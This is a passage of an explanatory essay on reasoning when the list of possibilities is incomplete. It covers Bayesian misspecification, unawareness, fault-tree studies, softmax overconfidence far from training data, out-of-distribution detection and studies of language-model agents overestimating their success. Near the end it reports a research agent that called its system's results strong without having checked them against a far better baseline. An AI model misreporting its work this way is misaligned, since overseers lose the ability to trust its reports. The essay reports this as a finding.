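Both hypotheses are wrong by 0.2, so it may seem odd that the evidence favours one so heavily. The distance that matters is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If *p(x)* is the real probability of an outcome *x*, and *q(x)* is its probability under a hypothesis, the divergence is

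*D* = Σ *p(x)* ln[*p(x)* / *q(x)*],

where the sum runs over all the outcomes. It measures how quickly, on average, data from the real source count against the hypothesis in comparison with the truth. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. For one toss of the coin:

- the divergence for 0.6 is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.6) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.081;
- the divergence for 0.2 is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.8), or about 0.105.

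The gap is about 0.02356 per toss. Over 1,000 tosses it grows to 23.56, and *e* to the power 23.56 is about 17 billion.

The general result comes from Berk (1966), *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. Under certain conditions, as data accumulate, belief concentrates on the listed hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a version for very large families of hypotheses and worked out how fast belief concentrates. They assumed independent observations from one unchanging source and a finite smallest divergence. The prior must also give enough probability to hypotheses near the closest one, and the family must not be too complex.

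Berk also showed that belief may never settle when several hypotheses are equally close to the truth. Suppose the coin is fair, but the agent considers only 0.25 and 0.75 as the chance of heads. The odds in favour of 0.75 are 3 to the power of heads minus tails. Getting 516 heads and 484 tails in 1,000 tosses, which is ordinary for a fair coin, makes those odds nearly 2 quadrillion to 1. Over a long series of tosses, heads and tails alternate in the lead, and the agent swings from near-certainty of one false hypothesis to near-certainty of the other.

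A wrong list can be harmless if its closest hypothesis gives the right answer to the question that matters. Kleijn and van der Vaart give a common example. Someone estimating how one quantity depends on another, such as bread sales on temperature, may assume that the errors follow a bell curve when they don't. Under suitable conditions, the estimated relationship still approaches the true one with more data.

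But the closest hypothesis can also be the wrong one to act on. Suppose it rains on 40 per cent of days and the bread distributor considers only 0.2 and 0.6 as the chance of rain. The best order is 900 loaves, which is also what a distributor who believed 0.2 would order. The evidence instead favours 0.6, at which 700 and 800 are equally good and both better than 900. Compared with ordering 900, the distributor loses an average of $1.70 a day by ordering 700 or $0.70 by ordering 800. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how well a hypothesis predicts the data, not how much money the distributor loses by acting on it.

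The agent could have avoided all this by giving 0.4 even a tiny prior probability. With a prior of one in a million, 0.4 would typically have overtaken 0.6 after about 160 tosses. Bayesians therefore advise against giving a probability of zero to anything that could be true. They can also widen the list to include every chance of heads from 0 to 1. An agent who starts with all of these equally likely and sees 400 heads in 1,000 tosses will expect heads about 40 per cent of the time. But that agent still assumes the chance stays the same from toss to toss, and will miss the truth if somebody is switching coins.

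How easily someone can follow the Bayesian advice depends on why a possibility is missing from their list. *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty*, by Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde, distinguishes possibilities that a person has imagined but wrongly ruled out from those the person has never imagined. For example, an American roulette wheel has a pocket marked 00, which a European one lacks. A gambler who knows both kinds may wrongly think this wheel is European and rule out 00, and can correct the mistake by giving 00 a small probability. A gambler who has heard only of European roulette can't do this, because the possibility of 00 has never occurred to them.

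### Adding an entry for everything else

Bayesians usually deal with a possibly incomplete list by adding a catch-all, a single entry meaning "something not listed here". The philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony proposed one for scientific theories in 1970. Scientists are seldom sure that the existing theories include the true one, and they can express how much they doubt this by giving the catch-all a probability.

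Bayes' rule requires a prior for the catch-all and the probability of the evidence if the catch-all is true. The prior is fairly easy to choose. Someone who has often found explanations outside their original list might set it at 10 per cent, and someone who has rarely done so might set it at 1 per cent. The second probability is hard to assign because "something else" implies nothing definite about the evidence. Shimony recognised this difficulty, and the philosopher John Earman discussed it at length in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992).

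In the coin example, the result depends heavily on what "something else" means. Suppose the agent gives the catch-all a prior of 1 per cent, splits the rest equally between a 0.2 and a 0.6 chance of heads, and then sees 40 heads in 100 tosses. If "something else" means a fair coin, the probability of the catch-all rises from 1 per cent to about 89 per cent. If it means a coin with two heads, the first tail reduces that probability to zero. Neither reading is a better interpretation of "something else", and once the agent picks one, the catch-all becomes a third hypothesis on the list.

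A Bayesian can reply that the fair-coin version worked as intended. It treats every sequence of heads and tails as equally likely, so it gains probability whenever the listed hypotheses predict badly. The agent then learns that the list is wrong without knowing what is right. This is a good answer when the agent can list everything it might observe, even if it can't list the explanations. It doesn't help with a kind of observation that nobody expected, such as the coin disappearing.

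The catch-all also needs a result for each act. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, give the example of someone who can buy an umbrella, save the money or invest it in Haiti, and who thinks only about whether it will rain. Whatever the weather, the investment gains 10 if Haiti stays calm and loses 100 if there is a revolution, so investing has no single result under either "rain" or "no rain". In a catch-all row, no act has a single result. The distributor can put the chance of "something else" at 5 per cent and still not know whether 700 or 900 loaves would be better if it happened.

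Dekel and colleagues describe a way round this that the decision theorist Peter Fishburn suggested. The agent treats every possible combination of results, one for each action, as a state, instead of listing events. For the distributor, a state would be three numbers, the profits from ordering 700, 800 and 900 loaves. Rain is (21, 19, 17), and a flood is whatever three numbers it would produce. No state can be missing, because the list already includes every set of three numbers.

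This list is complete, but it is very hard to use. The distributor has to assign probabilities to every possible set of three profits after seeing only two of the profits, one for rain and one for dry weather. Savage's theorem would also require the distributor to rank bets on all these sets. Dekel and colleagues object that most such bets are artificial, and that no observer could ever see anyone make the choices between them that are supposed to reveal the probabilities.

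### The probability of inventing the wheel

John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, deny that anyone can give a probability to something nobody has yet imagined. They argue that nobody could discuss how likely the invention of the wheel was before the wheel existed, and that afterwards its invention was no longer uncertain. Kay (2020) writes in *Coronavirus*, "To identify a probability of inventing the wheel is to invent the wheel." He had earlier imagined describing a smartphone to Milton Friedman in 1976. Friedman would not have understood the description, so he could hardly have judged how likely anyone was to invent one.

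People can't give a probability to a description they don't have, but they may have a vaguer description that covers the same thing. Before the wheel was invented, people dragging stones could have bet on whether anyone would find an easier way to move them within fifty years, without knowing what it would be. A patent office can forecast how many patents it will grant next year, though it can't say what they will be for.

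Kay and King have reasoned this way about epidemics. Kay recalls that their book, which came out as Covid-19 was spreading, warned readers to expect an epidemic from a virus that did not yet exist. Nobody could have described that virus, but the category was clear enough for governments to prepare for it. Kay maintains that it makes no sense to ask how likely an outbreak was in Wuhan in December 2019, but a government did not need a probability for that event to decide whether to stockpile masks.

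The argument also works better for the wheel than for most inventions, because thinking of a wheel is a large part of inventing one. People often describe a machine long before anyone can build it. In an article for *Prospect*, Kay and King wrote that a century ago a pocket telephone that could also take photographs and give directions to an unknown place was beyond imagination. Yet in 1926 Nikola Tesla told *Collier's* that people would one day see and hear each other at any distance with a device that fitted in a waistcoat pocket.

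Kay and King have a stronger case when they question how useful such probabilities are. A ruler who thought it 60 per cent likely that someone would find an easier way to move stones would not have known whether to build roads, dig canals or breed oxen. The vaguer the category, the less its probability helps anyone choose what to do. Kay and King also say that most of the uncertainty people face lies somewhere between rare events with known odds and events that nobody could have conceived of, so their view does not rest entirely on the unimaginable.

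### Why one list cannot represent unawareness

A distributor may leave floods off its list of possibilities even though it could easily imagine them. Dekel and colleagues call a possibility an "unforeseen contingency" if the agent does not think of it when choosing, though the agent often could have with more time. They distinguish this from an event that the agent has considered and given a probability of zero. A remark that conveys no information, such as "the road might or might not flood", should make no difference to someone who has already considered floods, but it can change the decision of someone who has not.

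Economists first tried to model unawareness with the usual state space. John Geanakoplos described a scientist running a routine experiment, to whom it has never occurred that the ozone layer might be disintegrating. If it is, a strange result alerts her, but if it isn't, the result is normal and the possibility never occurs to her. Geanakoplos's model has two states. When the ozone is disintegrating, she considers only that state possible, and when it is intact, she considers both possible. Dekel and colleagues find this puzzling because in the second case she is supposed to be unaware that the ozone might be disintegrating, yet the model has her treating it as possible.

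They proved that the trouble is general. Let *E* be an event, meaning a set of states, such as all the states in which a flood closes the road. *K(E)* is the set of states in which the agent knows that *E* has happened, and *U(E)* is the set in which the agent is unaware of *E*. They impose three conditions on unawareness:

1. An agent who is unaware of *E* is also unaware of being unaware of *E*.
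2. An agent who is unaware of *E* does not know *E*, and does not know that it does not know *E*.
3. An agent never knows that it is unaware of the specific event *E*.

A standard model adds that the agent always knows that one of the states on the list is the true one. Together these assumptions rule out unawareness completely. The proof is short:

- Suppose the distributor is unaware of the flood. By condition 1, the distributor is also unaware of *U(flood)*, the event of being unaware of the flood.
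- Condition 2, applied to that event, means that the distributor does not know that they do not know *U(flood)*.
- By condition 3, the distributor never knows *U(flood)*. "The distributor does not know *U(flood)*" is therefore true in every state on the list.
- The distributor knows anything that is true in every state, and so does know that they do not know *U(flood)*. This contradicts the second step, so the distributor cannot have been unaware of the flood.

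Some models drop the assumption that the agent always knows what is true in every state. They may keep the weaker assumption that an agent who knows something also knows whatever follows from it. Dekel and colleagues showed that if an agent in such a model is unaware of something, it knows nothing at all.

The problem is that a single list describes both what the economist writing the model thinks could happen and what the agent thinks could happen. To model a distributor who hasn't thought of floods, the economist needs two lists, one for the economist that includes floods and one for the distributor that omits them. Several later models do this. The theorem therefore limits only models with a single list, and does not show that unawareness is impossible to describe mathematically.

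People can also suspect that they have missed an event, since Condition 3 rules out only their knowing which one. They can't find the missing event by rereading the list, however carefully, so they have to look at their records, look at predictions that have gone wrong, or ask other people what they would add.

### Counting what has appeared only once

The first check uses records. Suppose the distributor has logged the cause of each of the last 100 late deliveries, and 8 of the causes appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to his wartime colleague Alan Turing, puts the chance that the next late delivery has a cause not yet in the log at

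number of causes seen once ÷ number of observations = 8 ÷ 100 = 0.08.

The reason is that 8 of the 100 entries have a cause that appears nowhere else in the log, so each would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 99. If the next delay comes from the same source as the others, the chance that its cause is new should also be about 8 per cent. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 8 causes, and the real chance could easily be 4 or 12 per cent.

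The estimate measures something about causes that nobody has seen, and it needs no prior, but it assumes a stable source. If the distributor changes the route or starts using a new kind of van, the old log may be of little use for estimating new causes of delay. Knight's factory owner can't use the estimate because there is no long record of similar extensions.

The estimate also depends on how specifically the distributor describes the causes. If the only categories are "weather", "vehicle" and "driver", each will appear many times in the log and the estimate will be zero. The estimate will be 1 if the distributor records so much detail that no two entries match. It also weights causes by how often they occur, not by the damage they do. A flood that closes the road once in 10,000 deliveries adds almost nothing to the 8 per cent, though it might cost more than all the other delays together.

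### Looking for data that no hypothesis explains

Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses on the list with one another, but it doesn't show whether any of them fits the data. The second check is to calculate how surprising the data would be if each hypothesis in turn were true. After 100 tosses with 40 heads, the agent with two coins favours 0.6 over 0.2 by about 10 to 1. But a coin with a 0.6 chance of heads gives 40 or fewer heads in less than one in 20,000 runs of 100 tosses, and a coin with a 0.2 chance gives 40 or more in less than one in 250,000. Both hypotheses therefore look badly wrong long before the odds between them reach 17 billion to 1.

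A strict Bayesian may object that surprising data are no reason to reject a hypothesis unless another one explains them better, since every long sequence of tosses is very improbable under any coin. The statistician George Box, who used Bayesian methods, answered that criticising a model and estimating within it are different tasks that need different tools. In practice the two approaches give similar results. The probability of the catch-all that treated all sequences as equally likely rose from 1 to 89 per cent on these same 40 heads, which gave much the same warning.

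The check finds only the kinds of misfit the agent looks for. A machine that keeps repeating two heads and then three tails gives 40 heads in every 100 tosses, so an agent who lists a coin with a 0.4 chance of heads and counts heads will find nothing wrong. Counting how often heads follows heads would expose the pattern. But an agent who tries enough counts will eventually find a surprising one by luck, so it should choose most of them before seeing the data. No count can reveal a possibility that has not yet affected the data. For example, the distributor's sales may fit the two-row table until the day of the flood.

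### Asking other people

The remaining check is to ask people what is missing, and how they are asked matters. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they had published two years earlier. It used a fault tree, a diagram that groups the ways something can go wrong into branches, to show why a car might fail to start. The full tree had six main branches, for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief, and a seventh called "all other problems".

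Some students saw the full tree, while others saw a version missing three of the six main branches. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch they saw, including "all other problems". The experimenters warned them in the instructions that the main branches probably did not cover everything. People who noticed the gaps should have counted the missing causes under "other". The experimenters later repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

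| Group | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the reduced tree | "Other" if nothing were lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students moved only about a sixth of the missing branches' probability into "other" in the first case and just over a quarter in the second, and assigned the rest to the branches they could still see. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students. That is a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about two fifths, but there were only 29 of them across both trees. In a second study, lay people who saw a reduced tree also thought starting failures of any kind were less likely.

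These results compare people's guesses only with those of people who saw the full tree, so they do not show what share of failures each branch causes. The participants may also have had a sensible reason to keep "other" small, since anyone who hands out a diagram of car faults has presumably included the main ones. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation by varying how credible the tree's source seemed. They also tested whether people failed to think of the missing causes, and whether they were unsure which branch a cause belonged to and so put it under one they could see. They concluded that failing to think of causes was a broad threat to people's estimates, and that uncertainty about the branches could add to it.

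The experiment gives reason to doubt the prior assigned to the catch-all, which usually comes from someone looking at a list and judging how much is missing. It also suggests that people should write their own lists before seeing anyone else's. If each person has a 30 per cent chance of thinking of a particular possibility, and they think independently, the chance that five people all miss it is 0.7 to the power 5, or about 17 per cent.

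Two independent lists can show roughly how many possibilities both have missed. Suppose one person names 20 ways a delivery could fail and another names 15, with 10 in common. The second person found half of the first person's list. If their 15 are also half of all the ways it could fail, there are about 30 in total. The two lists together contain 25, so about 5 are still missing. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches.

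The estimate depends on the lists being independent, which is hard to achieve. People with similar experience name the same obvious dangers, so their lists overlap heavily and the estimate of what is missing comes out too low. Slovic and colleagues cite the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people living on flood plains treated recent floods as the worst that could happen and had trouble imagining any they had not experienced. The distributor would learn little about floods from five neighbours who had all moved to town in the same dry decade.

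Experts can also all overlook the same possibility. The Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had five emergency cooling systems that were supposed to back one another up. Engineers had run the electrical cables for the safety systems close together, and a single fire disabled all five. Someone might have made a good list of the ways each system could fail and still left out that fire.

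## Reading a learned model's confidence in an unfamiliar setting

The designers of a classifier fix its possible answers before training starts, and the trained program spreads its confidence over those answers whatever the input. It has no step for checking whether the list is too short, whereas a person who suspects this can ask a colleague what is missing. Its confidence figures can be accurate on data like the training examples and badly wrong on anything else.

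### What calibration promises

Suppose the bread distributor buys a well-calibrated forecasting program. This means that it rains on 70 per cent of the days for which the program gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, on 20 per cent of the days for which it gives 20 per cent, and so on. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) gives the equivalent definition for a program that picks one answer and attaches a confidence to it: among all predictions with confidence *p*, a fraction *p* should be correct.

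Researchers usually report the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into groups of similar confidence, find the gap between the average confidence and the share correct in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. If a program makes 60 predictions with confidence 0.9 and gets 48 right, and makes 40 with confidence 0.6 and gets 24 right, the gaps are 0.1 and 0, and the expected calibration error is 0.06.

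A calibrated forecast can still be useless. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, a program that forecasts a 0.3 chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but it does not help the distributor judge which days are more likely to be wet. Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence separates successes from failures. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

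Calibration also holds only for a particular stream of cases. In the distributor's old town, 0.63 was the right chance of rain after the barometer fell. Suppose the business moves to a town where it rains on 10 per cent of days instead of 30, and the barometer still falls before 80 per cent of wet days and 20 per cent of dry ones. The right figure is now 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31, but a program that learned from the old records will still give 0.63. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. A few months of local records would reveal the error, because rain and no rain are still the only answers. Shift is harder to deal with when the new setting contains something that is not among the answers.

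### Forcing every input into a listed class

A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, which training sets so as to reduce errors on a collection of examples. A network that sorts inputs into classes usually computes a score *f* for each class on its list, and then applies the softmax function to turn the scores into confidences:

confidence in class *k* = exp(*f*ₖ) ÷ Σ exp(*f*ᵣ),

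where exp means *e* to the power of the score and the sum runs over all the listed classes. The confidences always add up to one. If the only classes are "cat" and "dog", a photograph of a toaster must get at least 0.5 for one of them.

Suppose a camera in a bakery sorts loaves into brown and white by one measurement, their darkness *t*. The score for brown is 2*t* and the score for white is 0, so the confidence in brown is exp(2*t*) ÷ (exp(2*t*) + 1). These scores are ideal if the two kinds are equally common and their darkness follows bell curves centred on 1 for brown and −1 for white, each with a standard deviation of 1. At *t* = 1 the confidence is then 0.88, and 88 per cent of loaves that dark are brown.

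Now a black oven glove with a darkness of 5 falls onto the belt. The model's confidence that it is a brown loaf is 0.99995. Only about 3 brown loaves in 100,000 are that dark, so a training set of a few thousand loaves probably contained nothing like it. The confidence has gone up as the object moved away from the training data, because softmax uses only the ratio between how likely that darkness is for a brown loaf and for a white one. A darkness of 5 is very unlikely for a brown loaf but far more unlikely for a white one, so the confidence in brown is high.

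A Bayesian would say the fault lies in the list, not in the use of probabilities, and adding a catch-all category does fix this example. Suppose 1 per cent of the objects on the belt are not loaves, and their darkness is spread evenly between −10 and 10. Bayes' rule then gives an 88 per cent chance that the object at 5 is not a loaf, but only a 0.2 per cent chance for an object at 1. However, the result again depends on what we assume about the objects in the catch-all category. If they are paper bags whose darkness has the same distribution as that of brown loaves, the chance that the object at 5 is not a loaf falls to 2 per cent.

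### Confidence far from the training data

The oven glove is the simplest case of a theorem by Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A network of such units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region the class scores are straight-line functions of the input *x*:

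*f*(*x*) = *Vx* + *a*,

where *V* has a row of slopes for each class and *a* is a list of constants.

Take almost any input and multiply it by a larger and larger number α:

1. Because there are finitely many regions, the input eventually enters one that it never leaves.
2. From then on, each class score changes at a constant rate as α grows.
3. One class has the fastest rate, so its score pulls ahead of the others without limit.
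4. Softmax depends only on the gaps between scores, so the confidence in that class approaches 1.

The theorem states that for almost every *x* and any ε > 0, some multiple α*x* gets a confidence of at least 1 − ε.

Hein and colleagues proved this for most standard ways of connecting ReLU units. The proof requires that no two classes have identical rows of slopes in any region. Scores of 2*t* and 2*t* + 1 would break this condition, and the confidence would stay at 0.73 however dark the object was. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine this happening in a normally trained network. "Almost every" leaves out the rare directions in which two different rows give the same rate.

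The theorem also requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixels have a maximum brightness, so it does not apply directly to images, although the same procedure can in principle produce confident predictions on them. Most large language models use other kinds of unit and rescale their internal values at each layer, so the theorem does not cover them either.

Temperature scaling, the most common correction for overconfidence, divides every score by a constant chosen on familiar data, but it cannot solve this problem. If the constant is 2, the model's confidence for the oven glove falls from 0.99995 to 0.993, although its confidence for an object with a darkness of 10 is 0.99995 even after scaling. Discarding low-confidence answers does not help either, because these answers have high confidence.

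Some classifiers become less confident as inputs get farther from their training data. In a radial basis function network, each score is a sum of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from every example, all the scores approach zero, so with *K* classes each gets a confidence near 1/*K*. Hein and colleagues had no such guarantee for ordinary networks, so they trained the networks to give low confidence on images of random noise and on the most confidently classified image close to each one. Confidence also fell on unrelated sets of photographs, while accuracy on the original task stayed about the same.

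### Comparing several models

One way to expose misplaced confidence is to train several networks, together called an ensemble, from different random starting points. Users average the networks' confidences and treat disagreement as a warning. A Bayesian neural network extends the idea by putting a probability distribution over the network's adjustable numbers and averaging the predictions over all their possible values. Doing this exactly is impractical for a large network, so engineers use approximations. In one, called dropout, they repeat the prediction many times, switching off different random parts of the network each time.

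These methods assume that models which agree on the training data will disagree elsewhere, which is often but not always true. Three bakery classifiers with brown scores of 1.8*t*, 2*t* and 2.2*t* differ slightly on ordinary loaves, but all three classify the oven glove with confidence above 0.9998. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, shows the same failure in a network trained on handwritten digits and tested on pictures of clothing. Even with dropout, the network's uncertainty was very low for some of the clothes and high for some genuine digits. A Bayesian neural network also cannot give any probability to a missing class, because it averages over versions of the network that all have the same list of classes.

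Agreement between models can mislead even when they come from different companies. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked three leading models to predict whether they would succeed at programming tasks. The three made the same prediction for 87 per cent of the tasks, but only 13 per cent of those predictions were right, presumably because all three nearly always expected success. When the models reviewed finished work with instructions to look for bugs, they agreed on only 44 per cent of tasks and were right on 38 per cent of those.

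Averaging also loses information that a credal set keeps. If three models put the chance that a loaf is brown at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the average is 0.5, the same as if all three had put it at 0.5. Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025), in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, describe methods that keep the lowest and highest figures, called the lower and upper probabilities. The first case then gets a range of 0.3 to 0.7 and the second gets exactly 0.5, which separates ignorance from a well-supported even chance, as in Ellsberg's two urns. They tested their own measure of this kind of uncertainty by letting a classifier skip its most uncertain cases. The measure did well against established ones, particularly when there were many classes.

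Chau and colleagues use "Knightian uncertainty" for lack of knowledge in general, but a credal set over listed classes represents only ambiguity. For the oven glove, the three bakery classifiers produce a narrow and wrong range of about 0.99988 to 0.99998.

### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

A classifier can also decline to answer. In open-set recognition, it sorts familiar inputs into classes and rejects the rest. Wang (2025), in *Information Theory in Open-world Machine Learning*, relates open-set recognition to open-space risk, the danger of making confident predictions in regions with no training data. Typically the classifier measures how unusual an input is, perhaps by its distance from the training examples, and rejects anything beyond a threshold.

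The bakery could reject any object with a darkness outside −3 to 3. This rule would reject the oven glove, but it would also reject about 2 per cent of genuine loaves and let through a paper bag with a darkness of 1. Wang notes that most existing methods rely on rules of thumb like this one, which work well in practice but have no formal guarantee.

Out-of-distribution detection means telling whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. One approach is to estimate how common each kind of input was in training and reject rare ones. This would work if each input were a single measurement of darkness, but images have thousands of pixels, and Hein and colleagues cite studies in which such estimates were high for images from outside the training data.

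Another approach is to train the network on examples of what to reject. Du (2025), in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, argues that standard training reduces errors only on familiar data, so nothing in it encourages cautious boundaries between classes. Du proposes generating artificial outliers and teaching the network to tell them from familiar inputs. This assumes that the artificial outliers are enough like the real ones, so a detector that has learned to reject computer-generated gloves may still accept paper bags.

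Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that no method can, in general, detect everything unfamiliar. They imagine many possible worlds, each with one source of familiar inputs and one of unfamiliar inputs. An algorithm trains only on examples from the familiar source. Detection is learnable if a single algorithm, given enough examples, comes close to the lowest achievable error in every world.

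Detection is not learnable if every pair of sources is possible. Overlap is one obstacle. When brown loaves and paper bags can be equally dark, any rule for that darkness will misclassify one or the other. The best rule depends on how common bags are, which cannot be learned from a training set of loaves.

Ruling out overlap is not enough, because any training set leaves gaps between its examples. The same training set could come from a world where most future loaves fall into those gaps or from one where gloves do. Accepting objects in the gaps would let in the gloves in the second world, while rejecting them would throw away good loaves in the first. Fang and colleagues proved this for decision rules of limited flexibility, which include those of most ordinary networks, when the number of possible inputs is infinite.

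They also found cases in which detection is learnable. For fully connected networks and sources that don't overlap, it is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet that condition, but there are so many possible photographs that the result guarantees little for any real training set. In a more useful case, the unfamiliar images clearly differ from the familiar ones in both subject and style.

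Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, give conditions under which an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs. If unfamiliar inputs always lie more than some known distance from all familiar ones, the algorithm can accept anything within that distance of a training example and reject everything else. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training set grows. Detection is also possible when the sources of familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap and the density of one of them varies smoothly enough. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that the standard tests may have properties like these, which would explain why practical methods do better than the impossibility theorems imply.

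But applying the rule requires knowing the distance in advance, and the distance depends on inputs nobody has seen yet. A detector that separates photographs of animals from photographs of kitchens may score well because the two collections are so different, and the next unfamiliar input may be much closer to the familiar ones.

### How well language models predict their own success

Language models don't have to choose between listed classes. They apply softmax to the next fragment of text, and can combine fragments to write "I don't know" or describe something that has no name. But in tests from 2025 and 2026, their confidence was usually too high. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) criticizes developers for publishing new models with results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figures, which leaves users to rely on separate studies.

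Kaddour and colleagues gave 100 programming tasks to three models acting as agents, meaning they could read files, write code and run commands over many steps. A second agent built on the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate on review | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
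| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

The estimates were far too high and barely separated good work from bad. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. For the GPT model, this instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad work by about the same amount, and a simple statistical correction would have calibrated them better. For the other two models, the estimates fell further on failed tasks, though chance could explain the difference.

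Newer and stronger models have since replaced all three. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) ran a similar test on GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open models, and two much smaller ones. Before starting each task, the models estimated their chance of completing it. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 points, and the small models by 22 and 38. On a harder set of tasks, the figures were 15, 24 and 41.

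The models' overestimates changed little between the two sets, which is encouraging because anyone who has measured a steady bias can subtract it. One of the small models, Tmax-9B, solved 55 per cent of the first set and 32 per cent of the second, and its average estimate fell by almost as much but stayed too high. Subtracting the bias would not fix errors on individual tasks. The other small model, Qwen3.5-9B, estimated its chance of success at 88 per cent on a task that it failed in all 32 attempts. GLM-5.2 gave the same estimate for the same task and succeeded 26 times.

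Overconfidence can lead an agent to accept work it should decline. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine programming contracts in a row. A model earned $1 for each success and lost $1 for each failure. Each model was capable of about half the tasks, so accepting every contract would break even on average. Several models, notably the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, accepted fewer contracts after early failures and earned more. Others, such as GPT-4.1, hardly changed. All of them remained overconfident. The models' choices roughly maximised expected utility given their own estimates, so the choices were consistent, much as Savage required. They were still poor because the estimates were wrong.

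Agents can also stay confident despite their own poor results. One of the research agents in *ResearchGym* (2026) reported that its system was in a "strong state" when the system's average score was about 17 and the baseline's was 3,395. The agent had not run a comparison before making the claim.

Training can improve these estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model for the accuracy of the confidence it stated at each step of a task. The reward was

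1 − (*c* − *Y*)²,

where *c* is the stated confidence and *Y* is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the real chance of success is *p*, the average reward is 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)². This is highest when *c* equals *p*, so the agent gains nothing by exaggerating.

In simulated household tasks, this training reduced the expected calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12. Hathidara found that the agent had mainly learned which tasks it would fail, and was worse at telling successful from unsuccessful attempts at the same task. The method produces what Knight called statistical probability, because it relies on many similar tasks with known results.

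Calibration training carries over to mildly different settings. The method in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) had a lower calibration error than most competing methods on corrupted versions of familiar photographs, at every level of corruption. The models in *CALIBER* (2026) learned to state their confidence on mathematics problems and were also better calibrated on science and trivia questions, though some error remained. The paper treats a third set, of factual questions, separately as a more extreme shift. Methods differ more as the shift grows. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that one calibration method left general language ability almost unchanged after a harder shift, while another reduced it by an average of 21.3 points.

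### Training for a fixed world

Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, think the trouble begins with the mathematics that researchers use to define the task. They concentrate on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Its standard formalism is the Markov decision process. The agent observes the state of its environment, acts, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that stay the same throughout. The goal is a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that gives the highest expected value of

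*G* = *R*₁ + γ*R*₂ + γ²*R*₃ + …,

where *R*₁ is the first reward, *R*₂ the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is less than 1, so later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, a disaster 1,000 steps later has about 1/23,000 of the weight of an immediate one.

Most versions of the formalism also assume that the agent will work in the environment it trained in. In meta-learning, researchers relax this assumption by training an agent across many environments, but they then have to specify the range. An agent that has practised every kind of task in that range only has to recognise which kind it faces. Lehman and colleagues argue that such a world is still closed.

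Lehman and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that decides whether to eat mushrooms. During training, the size and thickness of the cap are enough to separate edible mushrooms from deadly ones. When the agent finds a new species, its network will classify the mushroom by its resemblance to known ones, but the sensible choice is probably to leave it alone. Suppose a meal adds 1 unit of utility and poisoning subtracts 1,000. Eating is worthwhile only if the chance of poison is below about 1 in 1,000. A softmax confidence of 0.99995 in "edible" would easily meet that threshold, even for a species unlike anything in the training data.

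A good novelty detector would flag the mushroom, but Lehman and colleagues point out that detecting a new situation does not determine how to respond to it. A well-fed forager who walks away would only miss a snack, but a starving one might die. A self-driving car that detects an unfamiliar object on a motorway cannot walk away. It has to brake, swerve or continue, and braking hard for a plastic bag could cause a crash. The detector's output is the same in all these cases. Lehman and colleagues would rather imitate evolution, in which many strategies operate at once and events eliminate the ones that fail.

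### What broad training changes

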